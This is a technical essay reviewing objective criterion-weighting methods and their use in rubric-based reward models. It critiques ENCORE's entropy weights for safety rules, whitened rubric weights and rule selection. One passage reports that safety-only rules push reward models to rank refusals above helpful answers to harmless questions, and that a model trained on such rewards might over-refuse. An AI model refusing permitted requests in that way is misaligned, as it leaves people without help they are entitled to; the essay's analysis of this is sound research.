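CILOS tends to give a criterion a high weight if choosing the best option on another criterion loses little of its score. The four responses rated earlier scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on privacy and 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 on non-violence. The best response on privacy has a non-violence score 11% below the highest, while the best response on non-violence has a privacy score 75% below the highest. CILOS therefore gives non-violence a weight of 0.87 and privacy a weight of 0.13. The entropy weight method gives privacy a weight of 0.99 from the same raw ratings.

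If all the options tie on a criterion, no choice loses anything on it, so CILOS gives it all the weight. IDOCRIW (integrated determination of objective criteria weights) counters this by multiplying the CILOS weights by entropy weights, which are zero for tied criteria, and rescaling the products. In the example, privacy gets a weight of 0.92 and non-violence 0.08.

LOPCOW (logarithmic percentage change-driven objective weighting) also favours a small relative spread. After max-min scaling, it compares the root mean square of each column with the standard deviation, and the weights are proportional to

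$$\ln\frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i r_{ij}^2}}{s_j} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{1}{CV_j^2}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of options. Suppose that four of five responses pass one test, and only one of the five passes another. The standard deviation is 0.4 in both columns, but LOPCOW gives the first test 7.2 times the weight of the second. The entropy weight method gives the second test 7.2 times the weight of the first.

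### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of criteria that varies most between options, called the first principal component. The analyst usually standardizes each criterion's scores to a standard deviation of 1 first. The component has one coefficient for each criterion, and the squared coefficients add up to 1 and can serve as weights.

*Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Wolny, 2025) lists resistance to redundancy among the advantages of this approach. Weights from the first component alone lack this advantage, because criteria that move together produce a combination with high variance. In the example with two overlapping criteria, the weights are 0.49 for non-violence, 0.50 for no threats and 0.01 for privacy.

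Analysts can also use several components, weighting each by the variance it accounts for, but the result depends heavily on how many components they keep. Adding the second component raises the weight of privacy from 0.01 to 0.34, and using all three gives the criteria exactly equal weights.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Rewards spread? | Penalizes overlap? | Depends on scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
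| Standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coefficient of variation | Yes, relative to the mean | No | Only on where the scale starts |
| CRITIC | Yes | Yes, and rewards conflict | Yes, through the spread |
| MEREC | Not directly; rewards low scaled scores | No | Very strongly |
| CILOS | No, tends to penalize it | No | On where the scale starts |
| IDOCRIW | Usually | No | On where the scale starts |
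| LOPCOW | No, penalizes relative spread | No | Yes |
| Principal components | Not after standardizing | No, the first component rewards it | Not after standardizing |

### What comparisons of the methods show

Researchers have mostly compared these methods by their stability. In *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications*, Nabavi, Wang and Rangaiah (2024) tested eight ranking methods on six chemical engineering decisions. They changed the data in three ways that ideally should not affect the choice: doubling a criterion's values and adding 3, replacing a criterion with its reciprocal, or removing about a tenth of the options.

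The entropy weights changed more than the CRITIC and standard deviation weights in all three tests. Over the 144 combinations of change, decision and ranking method, the top option changed 12 times with standard deviation weights, 17 times with entropy weights and 22 times with CRITIC weights. (The printed total for CRITIC is 26, but the entries add up to 22.) Doubling scores and adding 3 left the CRITIC weights unchanged, but the top option still changed in 6 of 48 cases because the ranking methods also rescale the scores.

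On Mukhametzyanov's overlapping sets of options, the CRITIC weights varied more than the standard deviation weights but less than the entropy weights. A criterion's highest CRITIC weight was at most 1.41 times its lowest. Wolny nevertheless gives entropy, CRITIC and principal components the top mark for stability. He bases his marks on his reading of the literature and his own experience, and the tests of the entropy method contradict the mark he gives it.

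Anagnostopoulou and colleagues randomly changed their scaled data by 1% to 25% and measured how much the weights moved. On their stability index, where 1 means no change, MEREC averaged 0.995, the coefficient of variation and standard deviation about 0.95, CRITIC 0.91 and entropy 0.90. They dropped CRITIC and entropy and combined the other three methods. But MEREC's stability came partly from the scaling, which largely fixed its weights in advance, and equal weights would have scored 1 because they don't depend on the data.

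They then ranked the panels with four methods, and the same thermoplastic design came first every time. They consider this strong evidence that the methodology is reliable, but that design is the best of the nine on seven of the ten criteria, so a wide range of weights would have put it first.

Agreement between weighting methods is weak evidence that the weights are correct. The standard deviation, the coefficient of variation and entropy all measure spread, so they can agree even if spread has nothing to do with importance. None of these studies checks the weights against a correct answer, because a decision matrix doesn't contain one.

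### Whitened weights for rubric rewards

Reward designers can make such a check, at least in part, because they have pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Overlapping criteria are also a serious problem for them. Many now score responses with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that each response either meets or fails. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one response explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative response gets a higher score because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

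Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. A language model writes criteria for a prompt after seeing eight sample responses. Whenever more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The reasoning, which is also the usual argument in MCDA, is that a criterion many responses meet does not distinguish them well. RRD then removes criteria that largely repeat others or seem to favour worse responses, and computes weights to deal with the remaining correlations among the criteria.

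The weights come from whitening, a transformation that turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. RRD gives every transformed score the same weight and converts the result back into weights for the original criteria:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each criterion and the covariance of each pair, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For the example with two overlapping criteria, the formula gives weights of 0.34 for non-violence, 0.25 for no threats and 0.41 for privacy, a milder correction than CRITIC's.

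Whitening and CRITIC treat spread in opposite ways. If the criteria are uncorrelated, whitening gives each one a weight proportional to $1/s_j$, so a criterion with more spread gets less nominal weight and all the criteria have equal effective weight. A yes-or-no criterion that half of the responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.5. If only 5% meet it, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the weight is 2.3 times as high.

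Shen and colleagues derive the weights from a limit on the probability that the rubric prefers the wrong response. They treat each criterion's verdict on a pair as a signal of strength $\mu_k$ plus noise, and show that

$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\Big)$$

The numerator grows when informative criteria get more weight, and the denominator grows when the weighted noise is large or correlated. If the strengths were known, the best weights would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Estimating the strengths requires preference labels, which RRD doesn't use. Shen and colleagues instead assume that all the strengths are non-negative after whitening. Under that assumption, equal weights on the whitened scores give the best worst-case result.

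That assumption is stronger than it sounds. For two equally noisy criteria with a correlation of 0.9, it fails when one is more than 1.6 times as informative as the other. In the formula, $\Sigma$ describes only noise, but it is estimated from unlabelled scores, which also correlate because good responses tend to meet many criteria. Whitening can therefore lower the weights of two criteria because their scores both reflect real quality.

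The weights still worked well in practice. This table shows how often two judge models picked the better response, in percent, on JudgeBench (350 difficult pairs) and PPE (about 10,000 pairs with human preferences):

| Judge and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
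| RRD, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the better rubric accounts for 14.4 of the 17.7 points gained, and whitening accounts for the other 3.3. Whitening beats weights from a language model by 0.9 points there, or about three pairs, so its consistent lead across all four columns is more convincing than any single figure.

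Another test supports the idea that whitening helps by correcting for overlap between criteria. When Shen and colleagues let the search for new criteria run longer, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights fell only from 73.3% to 73.1%. They attribute the larger drop to noise from correlated criteria.

Yang and colleagues tested the whitened weights separately from the rest of RRD, using the same criteria and verdicts for every weighting method. Whitening beat equal weights by an average of 1.7 percentage points on six benchmarks. When they trained three models with the resulting rewards, whitening beat equal weights on 13 of 15 measures. Their own method, which asks a language model which of two criteria matters more, gained 2.6 points on the six benchmarks, though they tuned two of its settings for each benchmark. They criticize whitening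 for ignoring the relative importance of the criteria.

The benefit of whitening is much less clear for safety. Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train two models and evaluated them on BiGGen Bench, a test of several abilities. Compared with equal weights, whitened weights raised the overall score from 81.3 to 82.8 for Qwen3-4B and from 68.6 to 71.1 for Llama 3.1-8B. The safety score rose only from 79.4 to 79.5 for Qwen and did not change for Llama.

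RRD's check for misdirected criteria discards any criterion that scores a weak model's responses higher than a strong model's. Shen and colleagues warn that this check can fail where people prefer caution or certain refusals, and recommend switching it off or adapting it in such cases.

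## ENCORE: less weight for safety rules with high rating entropy

Whitening gives a widely spread criterion less weight so that it doesn't dominate the total through its spread alone. ENCORE (entropy-penalized compositional rewarding) also gives less weight to rules with scattered ratings, but on the grounds that these rules are worse at predicting which response people prefer. Li, Chen and colleagues posted the method in March 2025 and presented a shorter version, *ENCORE* (2026), at the AAAI conference. They found a strong correlation between high entropy and poor prediction, but neither their theorem nor their benchmark results show that low entropy makes a rule reliable.

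### From ratings to weights

The rules come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The group had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and used an algorithm to keep the 100 that overlapped least. For ENCORE, the group used GPT-4 to help pick the ten most critical and representative of these. The rule on discrimination, for example, requires that a response not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation.

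The responses come from two public collections of preference pairs, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten rules, producing roughly 1.4 million ratings. Li and colleagues then trained a multi-head reward model with eight billion parameters on these ratings.

Finally, they compute the rating entropy $H_k$ of each rule over the whole training set and turn it into a weight:

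$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. In the earlier table of four responses, privacy had an entropy of 1.39 and non-violence 0.56. With the default temperature of 2, privacy gets a weight of 0.40 and non-violence 0.60. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights would be 0.16 and 0.84. A very high temperature would bring both close to 0.5.

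The quantity $e^{H}$ is the effective number of ratings a judge uses. It equals 9 if nine ratings occur equally often. At a temperature of 2, a rule's weight is proportional to one over the square root of this number, so a rule with nine equally common ratings gets a third of the weight of a rule with constant ratings. If the judge rates in steps of 0.1, no rule can get more than 3.3 times the weight of another. The real differences may be smaller, because when Li and colleagues asked the same judge directly for scores between 0 and 1 in the earlier paper, it mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. With only three ratings in use, no rule can get more than 1.7 times the weight of another.

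Rounding also affects the weights. If a rule's ratings are 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, rounding them to one decimal place reduces the entropy from 1.39 to zero. This would double the rule's weight relative to the other rules, even though no rating changes by more than 0.02.

### The correlation with accuracy

Li and colleagues justify these weights by comparing each rule's entropy with its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher rating to the response that people preferred. Across the ten rules, they found a correlation of −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. The pattern also appeared when they had the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct rate all 170,000 samples of HH-RLHF. In the longer preprint, they report a correlation of −0.89 with 20 rules.

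These correlations are strong, but each of the three main ones comes from only ten points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the HH-RLHF figure runs from about −0.96 to −0.45. That interval assumes the rules are independent, which is doubtful when one judge applies all of them to the same responses. The combined figure reuses the data behind the other two, so it isn't a third test. Both judges belong to the Llama family, so the pattern could partly reflect how those models use a rating scale.

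The preprint also reports a check using differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. Unlike rating entropy, it increases when the ratings move further apart. It correlated less strongly with accuracy than rating entropy did. The concentration of ratings on particular values, rather than how widely they spread, may be what predicts accuracy in these data.

The correlation can't hold down to zero entropy. Li and colleagues' formula counts a rule as correct on a pair only if it rates the preferred response strictly higher, so a tie is an error. If 95% of a rule's ratings are identical, at least 90% of the pairs are ties and its accuracy can't exceed 10%. To reach 60% accuracy, a rule must give at least 30% of the responses a rating other than its most common one, which means its entropy is at least 0.61. A rule with constant ratings has zero accuracy by this measure,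 yet ENCORE gives it the highest weight.

The group replies that constant ratings are unlikely in practice, but nearly constant ones are quite likely for some rules. Its pool of 100 rules includes one against explaining how to engage in trafficking, which very few responses in an ordinary dataset would do. Because the weights have to add up to 1, a high weight on such a rule shrinks the reward differences that the other rules produce.

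### Why scattered rules might be less accurate

Li and colleagues compare high-entropy rules to random guessing. They also suggest that human annotators may be "low-entropy raters", more decisive than the judge model. The preference labels can't show this, because the annotators chose between two responses rather than rating each one on a scale.

Irrelevant rules are another possible explanation. In the earlier paper, Li and colleagues asked the judge whether a response followed a rule, with yes and no as the only answers. When the rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection in a conversation about cybercrime, the probabilities of the two answers fluctuated. They fixed this by adding a third answer, "Irrelevant".

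If ENCORE's ratings have the same problem, a rule that rarely applies would have both scattered ratings and low accuracy, which would produce the correlation. Reducing the rule's weight would remove some noise from conversations where it doesn't apply, but would also weaken it in the few where it does. A privacy rule, for example, would count for less even when a user asks for someone's home address. Letting the judge mark a rule as irrelevant would deal with the noise without weakening the rule where it applies.

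The accuracy figures also depend on the labels, so a head that looks unreliable on one dataset may do well on another. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim?*, a forum post, tests ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 labelled heads. Only one head predicted human judgements better than chance on HH-RLHF, while 17 or 18 did on RewardBench and HelpSteer2.

Work from the same group provides some evidence against the HH-RLHF labels. Li and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 pairs from the dataset, once with the original human labels and once with labels computed from the judge's ratings. The models trained on the human labels scored 91.2 on a safety benchmark, and the others scored 93.7. When a rule disagrees with a label in this dataset, the label is sometimes wrong.

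### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues also support the method with a theorem about learning the weights from preference labels. The learning procedure starts with all the weights at or near zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error on one pair is

$$\ell = \ln\left(1 + e^{-G}\right)$$

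where $G$ is the weighted total of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Differentiating this with respect to the weight of rule $k$, setting all the weights to zero and adding up the pairs gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[\psi_k(y_i^{+}) - \psi_k(y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected responses in pair $i$. If the rule rates the two kinds of response equally on average, the sum is zero and does not change the weight.

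The theorem gives this result for a "maximally entropic" rule, but defines such a rule as one that does not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. The proof also treats the ratings as independent of the preference label. The result depends entirely on this assumption, because entropy doesn't appear in the derivative. The theorem therefore holds for uninformative rules, whether their entropy is high or low.

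A rule can have the highest possible entropy and still be perfectly accurate. Suppose that in five pairs the preferred responses score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the rejected ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the same order. All ten ratings are different, so the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the maximum for ten ratings. Yet the preferred response scores higher in every pair. The derivative is −1.25, so gradient descent raises the weight and would keep raising it for as long as training continued.

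If we add a rule that rates every response 0.9, its derivative is always zero, so a weight that starts at zero stays there. ENCORE, however, gives this rule 0.76 of the weight and the perfectly accurate rule 0.24. A rule that assigns 0 or 1 by coin toss has an entropy of only 0.69, so ENCORE would give it more than twice the weight of the accurate rule.

In the conference version, Li and colleagues add that the effect also holds in less extreme cases, so that entropy is a "smooth proxy for informativeness". They correctly reason that a large random component in a rule's ratings weakens its influence on the learned weight, and random errors usually do increase entropy. But real differences between responses increase it too, and the theorem gives no way to tell the two apart. Whether high-entropy rules are uninformative in a particular dataset is an empirical question, and the theorem adds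 no evidence on it beyond the correlation.

### Results on RewardBench

Li and colleagues tested the weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. That part has 740 pairs of responses in five subsets, and a reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher. The better response is a refusal in the Do Not Answer subset and an answer in XSTest Should Respond, where the questions are harmless but contain alarming words.

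The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right. It merges the other three subsets, where a refusal is always the better response. The last row gives the results that Li and colleagues reported in the earlier paper for the Skywork reward model, which supplied the network's initial weights.

| Reward model | Do Not Answer (136 pairs) | Should Respond (250 pairs) | Other three subsets (354 pairs) | Safety score |
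|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 98.6 | 88.5 |
| Learned gating | 77.2 | 73.6 | 98.3 | 86.0 |
| Equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 98.6 | 85.5 |
| Random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 84.2 |
| Skywork, before retraining | 77.2 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

Learned gating trains a small neural network to choose the weights. ENCORE scores 2.5 points higher without such training, which is attractive if the result holds up. The score for random weights is an average over three draws.

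ENCORE gets 22 more pairs right than equal weights do, 17 in Do Not Answer (77% of the gain) and 5 in Should Respond. Compared with learned gating, it gets 20 more right in Do Not Answer and 3 fewer in Should Respond. A gain of 17 pairs out of 136 is probably too large to be due to the chance selection of questions in the subset. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, which would show how much the score varies when the same network is retrained from a different random start.

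The comparison with the last row is more worrying, because Skywork scored 92.7 before retraining and even its earlier version scored 90.8. ENCORE gets 20 more pairs right than Skywork in Do Not Answer, but 60 fewer in Should Respond. Learned gating, equal weights and random weights all show a similar drop on harmless questions, so the entropy weights did not cause it. A likely cause is that all ten rules concern safety. A refusal rarely violates any of them, so the ratings do little to train the reward model to score a helpful answer above a refusal.

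A language model trained on such a reward might refuse too many harmless requests. Li and colleagues did not train one, so the benchmark scores are the only evidence of how the weights perform. Those scores measure how the reward model ranks existing responses, not what a language model would learn to write to get a high reward.

### Errors in the second results table

The group repeated the test starting from a different reward model, FsfairX. The reported safety scores are 83.1 for ENCORE, 80.6 for random weights and 77.7 for equal weights. But in the preprint's appendix, two ENCORE rows have identical scores on all five subsets and different averages, 87.3 and 83.1. The conference version includes only 83.1.

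The subset sizes show which one is right. Weighting the five scores (90.4, 99, 100, 98.7 and 68.8) by the number of pairs in each subset gives 87.3. The same calculation gives 76.7 for equal weights, a point less than the printed figure. ENCORE's lead over equal weights is therefore 10.5 points, about twice what the table shows. With the corrected score, ENCORE is also slightly ahead of the original FsfairX model, which scored 86.6, instead of behind it.

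With this starting model, ENCORE gets 78 more pairs right than equal weights. Of these, 67 are in Should Respond, where accuracy rises from 42.0% to 68.8%, and only 8 are in Do Not Answer. The weights come from the judge's ratings and don't depend on the starting model, so the same change in weights mainly improved refusals in the other model and answers to harmless questions in this one. This makes it hard to say what the weights improve in general.

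Equal weights are also an unusually weak baseline here, since the random draws score almost four points higher. Part of ENCORE's lead may come simply from not using equal weights.

### Comparisons that are missing

ENCORE may also even out the rules' effective weights, because rules with high rating entropy often have a large standard deviation too. If so, it could improve the ranking even if entropy were unrelated to accuracy. One could test this by dividing each head's scores by their standard deviation and then using equal weights. Li and colleagues did not include this baseline, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from giving low-entropy rules more weight and how much from evening out the rules' influence.

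ENCORE also leaves out the procedure that its theorem describes, which is to fit ten weights to 70,000 labelled pairs. This fit would take little computation and would show directly whether the labels favour low-entropy rules. Learned gating is a poor substitute because its weights change from one prompt to the next and it has many more parameters to fit.

The group tested averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy, which beat random selections but did worse than weighting all ten. The high-entropy rules therefore seem to contain useful information, which fits poorly with the comparison to random guessing.

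ENCORE's clearest advantage is that it computes the weights without preference labels. A developer who has ratings but no labels can't fit the weights directly and might want a rule of thumb. But without labels, the developer also can't check whether the correlation between entropy and accuracy holds for a new judge or a new set of rules. The published measurements all come from the group that proposed the method, and a small labelled sample would be a safer basis for using it than those measurements alone.

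### Choosing the rules on which two responses differ

The group's earlier method comes much closer to the reasoning behind MCDA. Instead of giving each rule one weight for the whole dataset, Li and colleagues choose five of the 100 rules for every pair. They pick the rules with the highest value of

$$|\psi_k(A) - \psi_k(B)| + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x, k)$$

where the first term is the difference between the two responses' ratings on rule $k$, and the second measures how similar the rule's wording is to the prompt $x$. The constant $\gamma$, which they set to 2, controls how much relevance counts. The response with the higher average on the five chosen rules becomes the preferred one, and a reward model learns from these labels. Because rating every pair on 100 rules is expensive, a smaller model, the Rule Adapter, learns to predict which five rules to use. The published version, Li, Gao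 and colleagues (2025), in *RuleAdapter*, keeps this selection rule.

One example is a request for a handbook on social media for the armed forces. Only one of the two responses discusses privacy and security, and the method selects three rules on privacy and one on cybersecurity. Both responses satisfy a rule about authenticity almost equally, so the method leaves it out, even though it is more relevant to the prompt than most rules.

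When a judge compares two responses on 100 rules, picking the five rules with the largest score differences also tends to pick the judge's largest errors. For a request about pet videos, the selected rules include one on privacy-preserving practices, although neither response discusses privacy. The judge's scores, which run from −1 to 1 in this method, differed by 0.53 on that rule.

This method also has a theorem, which states that choosing the rules with the largest rating differences gives the most information about which response is truly better. The proof assumes that a rule with a rating difference of $d$ is right with probability $1/(1 + e^{-|d|})$, or 62% for a difference of 0.5 and 73% for a difference of 1. Under that assumption, a larger difference is more informative by definition. (The proof also wrongly adds up the information from the five rules as if none of it overlapped,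 but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion.) Neither this theorem nor ENCORE's tests the link between ratings and true quality, because this one assumes that large differences are reliable and ENCORE's assumes that high-entropy ratings are uninformative.

The two methods treat many rules similarly. Both favour a rule that rates half of the responses 0.1 and the other half 0.9, because its entropy is low and its differences can be large. Both disfavour a rule whose ratings are spread evenly over ten values between 0.50 and 0.59. But ENCORE gives the highest weight to a constant rule, which the earlier method would select only for its relevance. The methods also differ on the perfectly accurate rule in the counterexample, which has maximum entropy and a difference of 0.5 in every pair. Li and colleagues suggest combining the methods by adding an entropy penalty to the selection formula,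 but leave this to future work.

The earlier method scores higher than ENCORE on RewardBench. Li and colleagues started from Skywork, trained on only 1,000 pairs and reached 95.1, compared with 93.9 when they averaged all 100 rules and 93.3 when they used five random rules per pair. With selected rules, the model got 13 more pairs right in Do Not Answer than with all the rules, but 6 fewer in Should Respond. Most of the 6.6-point difference from ENCORE comes from harmless questions, on which Li and colleagues' model still got 93.2% right. The training procedures differ in several ways, so the scores don't show that choosing rules by difference is better than weighting them by entropy.

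Some of the gain may also come from tuning. Li and colleagues compared different numbers of rules and values of $\gamma$ on RewardBench. Five rules scored 94.9 on average over two training runs, while three and ten rules both scored 93.9, so the peak at five could partly be luck. They criticize other researchers for searching for the best weights on the benchmark, because the test data then influence the method, but the same objection applies to their own tuning.

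Unlike ENCORE, the earlier paper also uses its reward model to train language models. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the average score rose from 54.2 to 56.8 for Llama 3.2-1B and from 76.7 to 77.4 for the 3B version. Li and colleagues did not train the same models with a reward based on all 100 rules, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from selecting rules.

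### Other ways to read high entropy

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) evaluates medical AI responses with a jury and computes the entropy of each juror's scores with the same formula as ENCORE. It treats higher entropy as a sign of finer discrimination, because a juror who uses many different scores can express small differences in harm. ENCORE would treat a rule with the same distribution of scores as unreliable.

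*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses an entropy that comes closer to measuring uncertainty about a rule, because it measures how much the verdicts of a panel of judge models vary when they apply the rule. Of the 13 settings tested, the one without instructions on how to interpret the rules had the highest or nearly the highest average entropy for all five rules compared. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from the rules' wording.

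The researchers also ranked 56 rules by their average entropy over 1,000 scenarios, using 12 strategies for interpreting them, to find the rules that most needed revision. They then trained a model to rewrite such rules, with an optional reward for staying close to the original text. If a rule matters but its wording is unclear, rewriting it is better than reducing its weight, which would leave the rule just as unclear to the judge.

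## Both entropy formulas applied to the same ratings

The entropy weight method and ENCORE both lower a criterion's weight as its entropy rises, but the first computes entropy on the responses' shares of a total and the second on how often each rating occurs. This invented table has ten responses, R1 to R10, with ratings from 0 to 1 on four rules:

| Rule | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8 | R9 | R10 |
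|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The judge gives every response the same rating on rule A. It gives five clear passes and five clear failures on rule B, ten different grades on rule C, and a single failure on rule D.

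### Counting responses and counting ratings

Exponentiating the rating entropy $H$ gives the effective number of ratings in use, $N = e^H$, which is 2 for rule B. Exponentiating the share entropy (before the division by $\ln m$) gives the effective number of responses that contribute to the total. For rule B this is 5, because five responses each contribute a fifth of the total and the others contribute nothing.

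In these terms, the entropy weight method with ten responses makes the weight proportional to $1 - e_j = \log_{10}(10/N)$, where $N$ counts responses. ENCORE, at its default temperature of 2, makes the weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts ratings.

| Rule | Responses holding the total | $\log_{10}(10/N)$ | Ratings in use | $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
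| B | 5 | 0.301 | 2 | 0.707 |
| C | 8.6 | 0.066 | 10 | 0.316 |
| D | 9 | 0.046 | 1.4 | 0.850 |

Each weight is the result divided by the sum of its column. The standard deviation method likewise divides each rule's standard deviation (0, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.3 for the four rules) by the sum of all four.

| Rule | Entropy weight method | ENCORE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
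| B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The choice of method matters most for R10, which has the top rating on B and C but is the only response to fail D. It ranks fourth with the entropy weight method, fifth with the standard deviation method and seventh with ENCORE.

### Decisive rules and graded rules

Both entropy methods give more weight to the decisive rule B than to the graded rule C. The entropy weight method gives B 4.6 times the weight of C because half of the responses contribute nothing to B's total. ENCORE gives B 2.2 times the weight of C because the judge used only two ratings for B.

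Neither calculation gives evidence about which rule is right more often. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and rule C separates all of them, while rule B separates 25 and leaves 20 tied. C is also the most informative of the four rules in Shannon's sense. For a response picked at random, the rating on C identifies it exactly, the rating on B narrows the choice to five, and the rating on A doesn't narrow the choice at all. An analyst who gave more weight to rules with more information, measured by rating entropy, would therefore weight the rules in the reverse of ENCORE's order.

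ENCORE's higher weight on B makes sense if the judge can distinguish a pass from a failure but not a 0.6 from a 0.7, because the finer grades on C would then be mostly noise.

### The constant rule

The methods differ most on rule A, since the entropy weight method gives it no weight and ENCORE gives it the largest. But rule A adds the same 0.31 to every ENCORE total, so its weight cannot change the ranking of these ten responses.

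The constant rule, A, still affects training. It takes 35% of the weight, so the differences between the totals shrink to 65% of what they would be without it, while the penalty for drifting away from the starting model stays the same size. This has the same effect on the training objective as leaving A out and multiplying the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by 1.5. With three constant rules, the factor would be 2.6. If a developer adds a few rules that every response satisfies, the model may therefore learn less from all the others.

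ENCORE applies its weights to the outputs of a trained network, and the head for rule A would have learned from examples in which the right output was always 0.9. It might well output 0.9 even for a new response that broke the rule. If it correctly output 0.2 instead, the rule's weight would lower ENCORE's total by 0.24.

Max-min scaling is undefined for the constant rule because the formula divides by the difference between the highest and lowest ratings, which is zero here. The analyst has to remove the rule by hand.

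### Recording violations instead of compliance

A developer could just as well record rule D as violations, with a 1 for R10 and a 0 for the other nine responses. R10 then accounts for the rule's whole total, so the effective number of responses falls from 9 to 1 and $1 - e$ rises from 0.046 to 1. The entropy weight of rule D rises from 0.11 to 0.73, while the weight of B falls from 0.73 to 0.22 and that of C from 0.16 to 0.05. If the developer uses these weights and subtracts the violations from the overall score, R10 drops from fourth place to last, although the judge's opinion of every response has not changed.

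The other two methods pass this test. One value still occurs nine times and another once, so the rating entropy stays at 0.33 and the standard deviation at 0.3. The entropy weight method fails because it responds to spread relative to the mean. Recording violations lowers the mean from 0.9 to 0.1, which raises the coefficient of variation from 0.33 to 3.

Mukhametzyanov recommends reversing criteria on which less is better before computing entropy weights. To show that this matters, he computes weights without reversing criteria 2 and 5 and compares them with his earlier results. But the earlier results come from max-min scaling, while the new weights match a calculation on raw values, so most of the difference comes from the scaling. None of the new weights differs from his raw-value weights by more than 0.013.

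The change is small because his data lie far from zero. He reverses a column by subtracting each value from the sum of its highest and lowest values, which lowers the mean of criterion 2 only from about 5,590 to 5,110. Safety ratings are much more susceptible to this problem because most responses comply with most rules, which puts the mean close to one end of the scale.

If every analyst followed his advice, they would all give rule D a weight of 0.11. Their results would then be consistent, but nothing in the method justifies giving the rule a weight of 0.11 rather than 0.73 because of a single failure.

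Reward designers can run into the same problem. *SAW* (2026), a method for training language models on several rewards, bases its weights on the coefficient of variation within each batch. It argues against the standard deviation because a reward on a wider numerical scale automatically has a larger one. Dividing by the mean solves this, but rule D's coefficient is still 0.33 or 3 depending on how the developer records it. If the developer records the violation as a penalty of −1, as is common in reinforcement learning, the mean is −0.1 and the coefficient is −3.

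### Scattered ratings that lie close together

Rating entropy passes the recording test because it does not depend on the numerical values of the ratings, but for the same reason it can be high when the spread is small. Suppose a fifth rule has ratings of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, each given to two responses. Its rating entropy is 1.61, more than twice that of rule B (0.69), but its standard deviation is 0.07, a seventh of B's.

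Both entropy methods give this rule less weight than B, but for opposite reasons. ENCORE gives it 0.63 times B's weight because the judge used five different ratings instead of two. The entropy weight method gives it about a seventieth of B's weight because the responses' ratings hardly differ.

ENCORE can also give two rules the same weight when their low scores affect a response's total score very differently. If nine responses score 0.9 on a rule and one scores 0.8, the rule has the same rating entropy as rule D and therefore the same weight, but the low score on D lowers a response's total score ten times as much as the 0.8 does.

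### Formulas with the sign reversed

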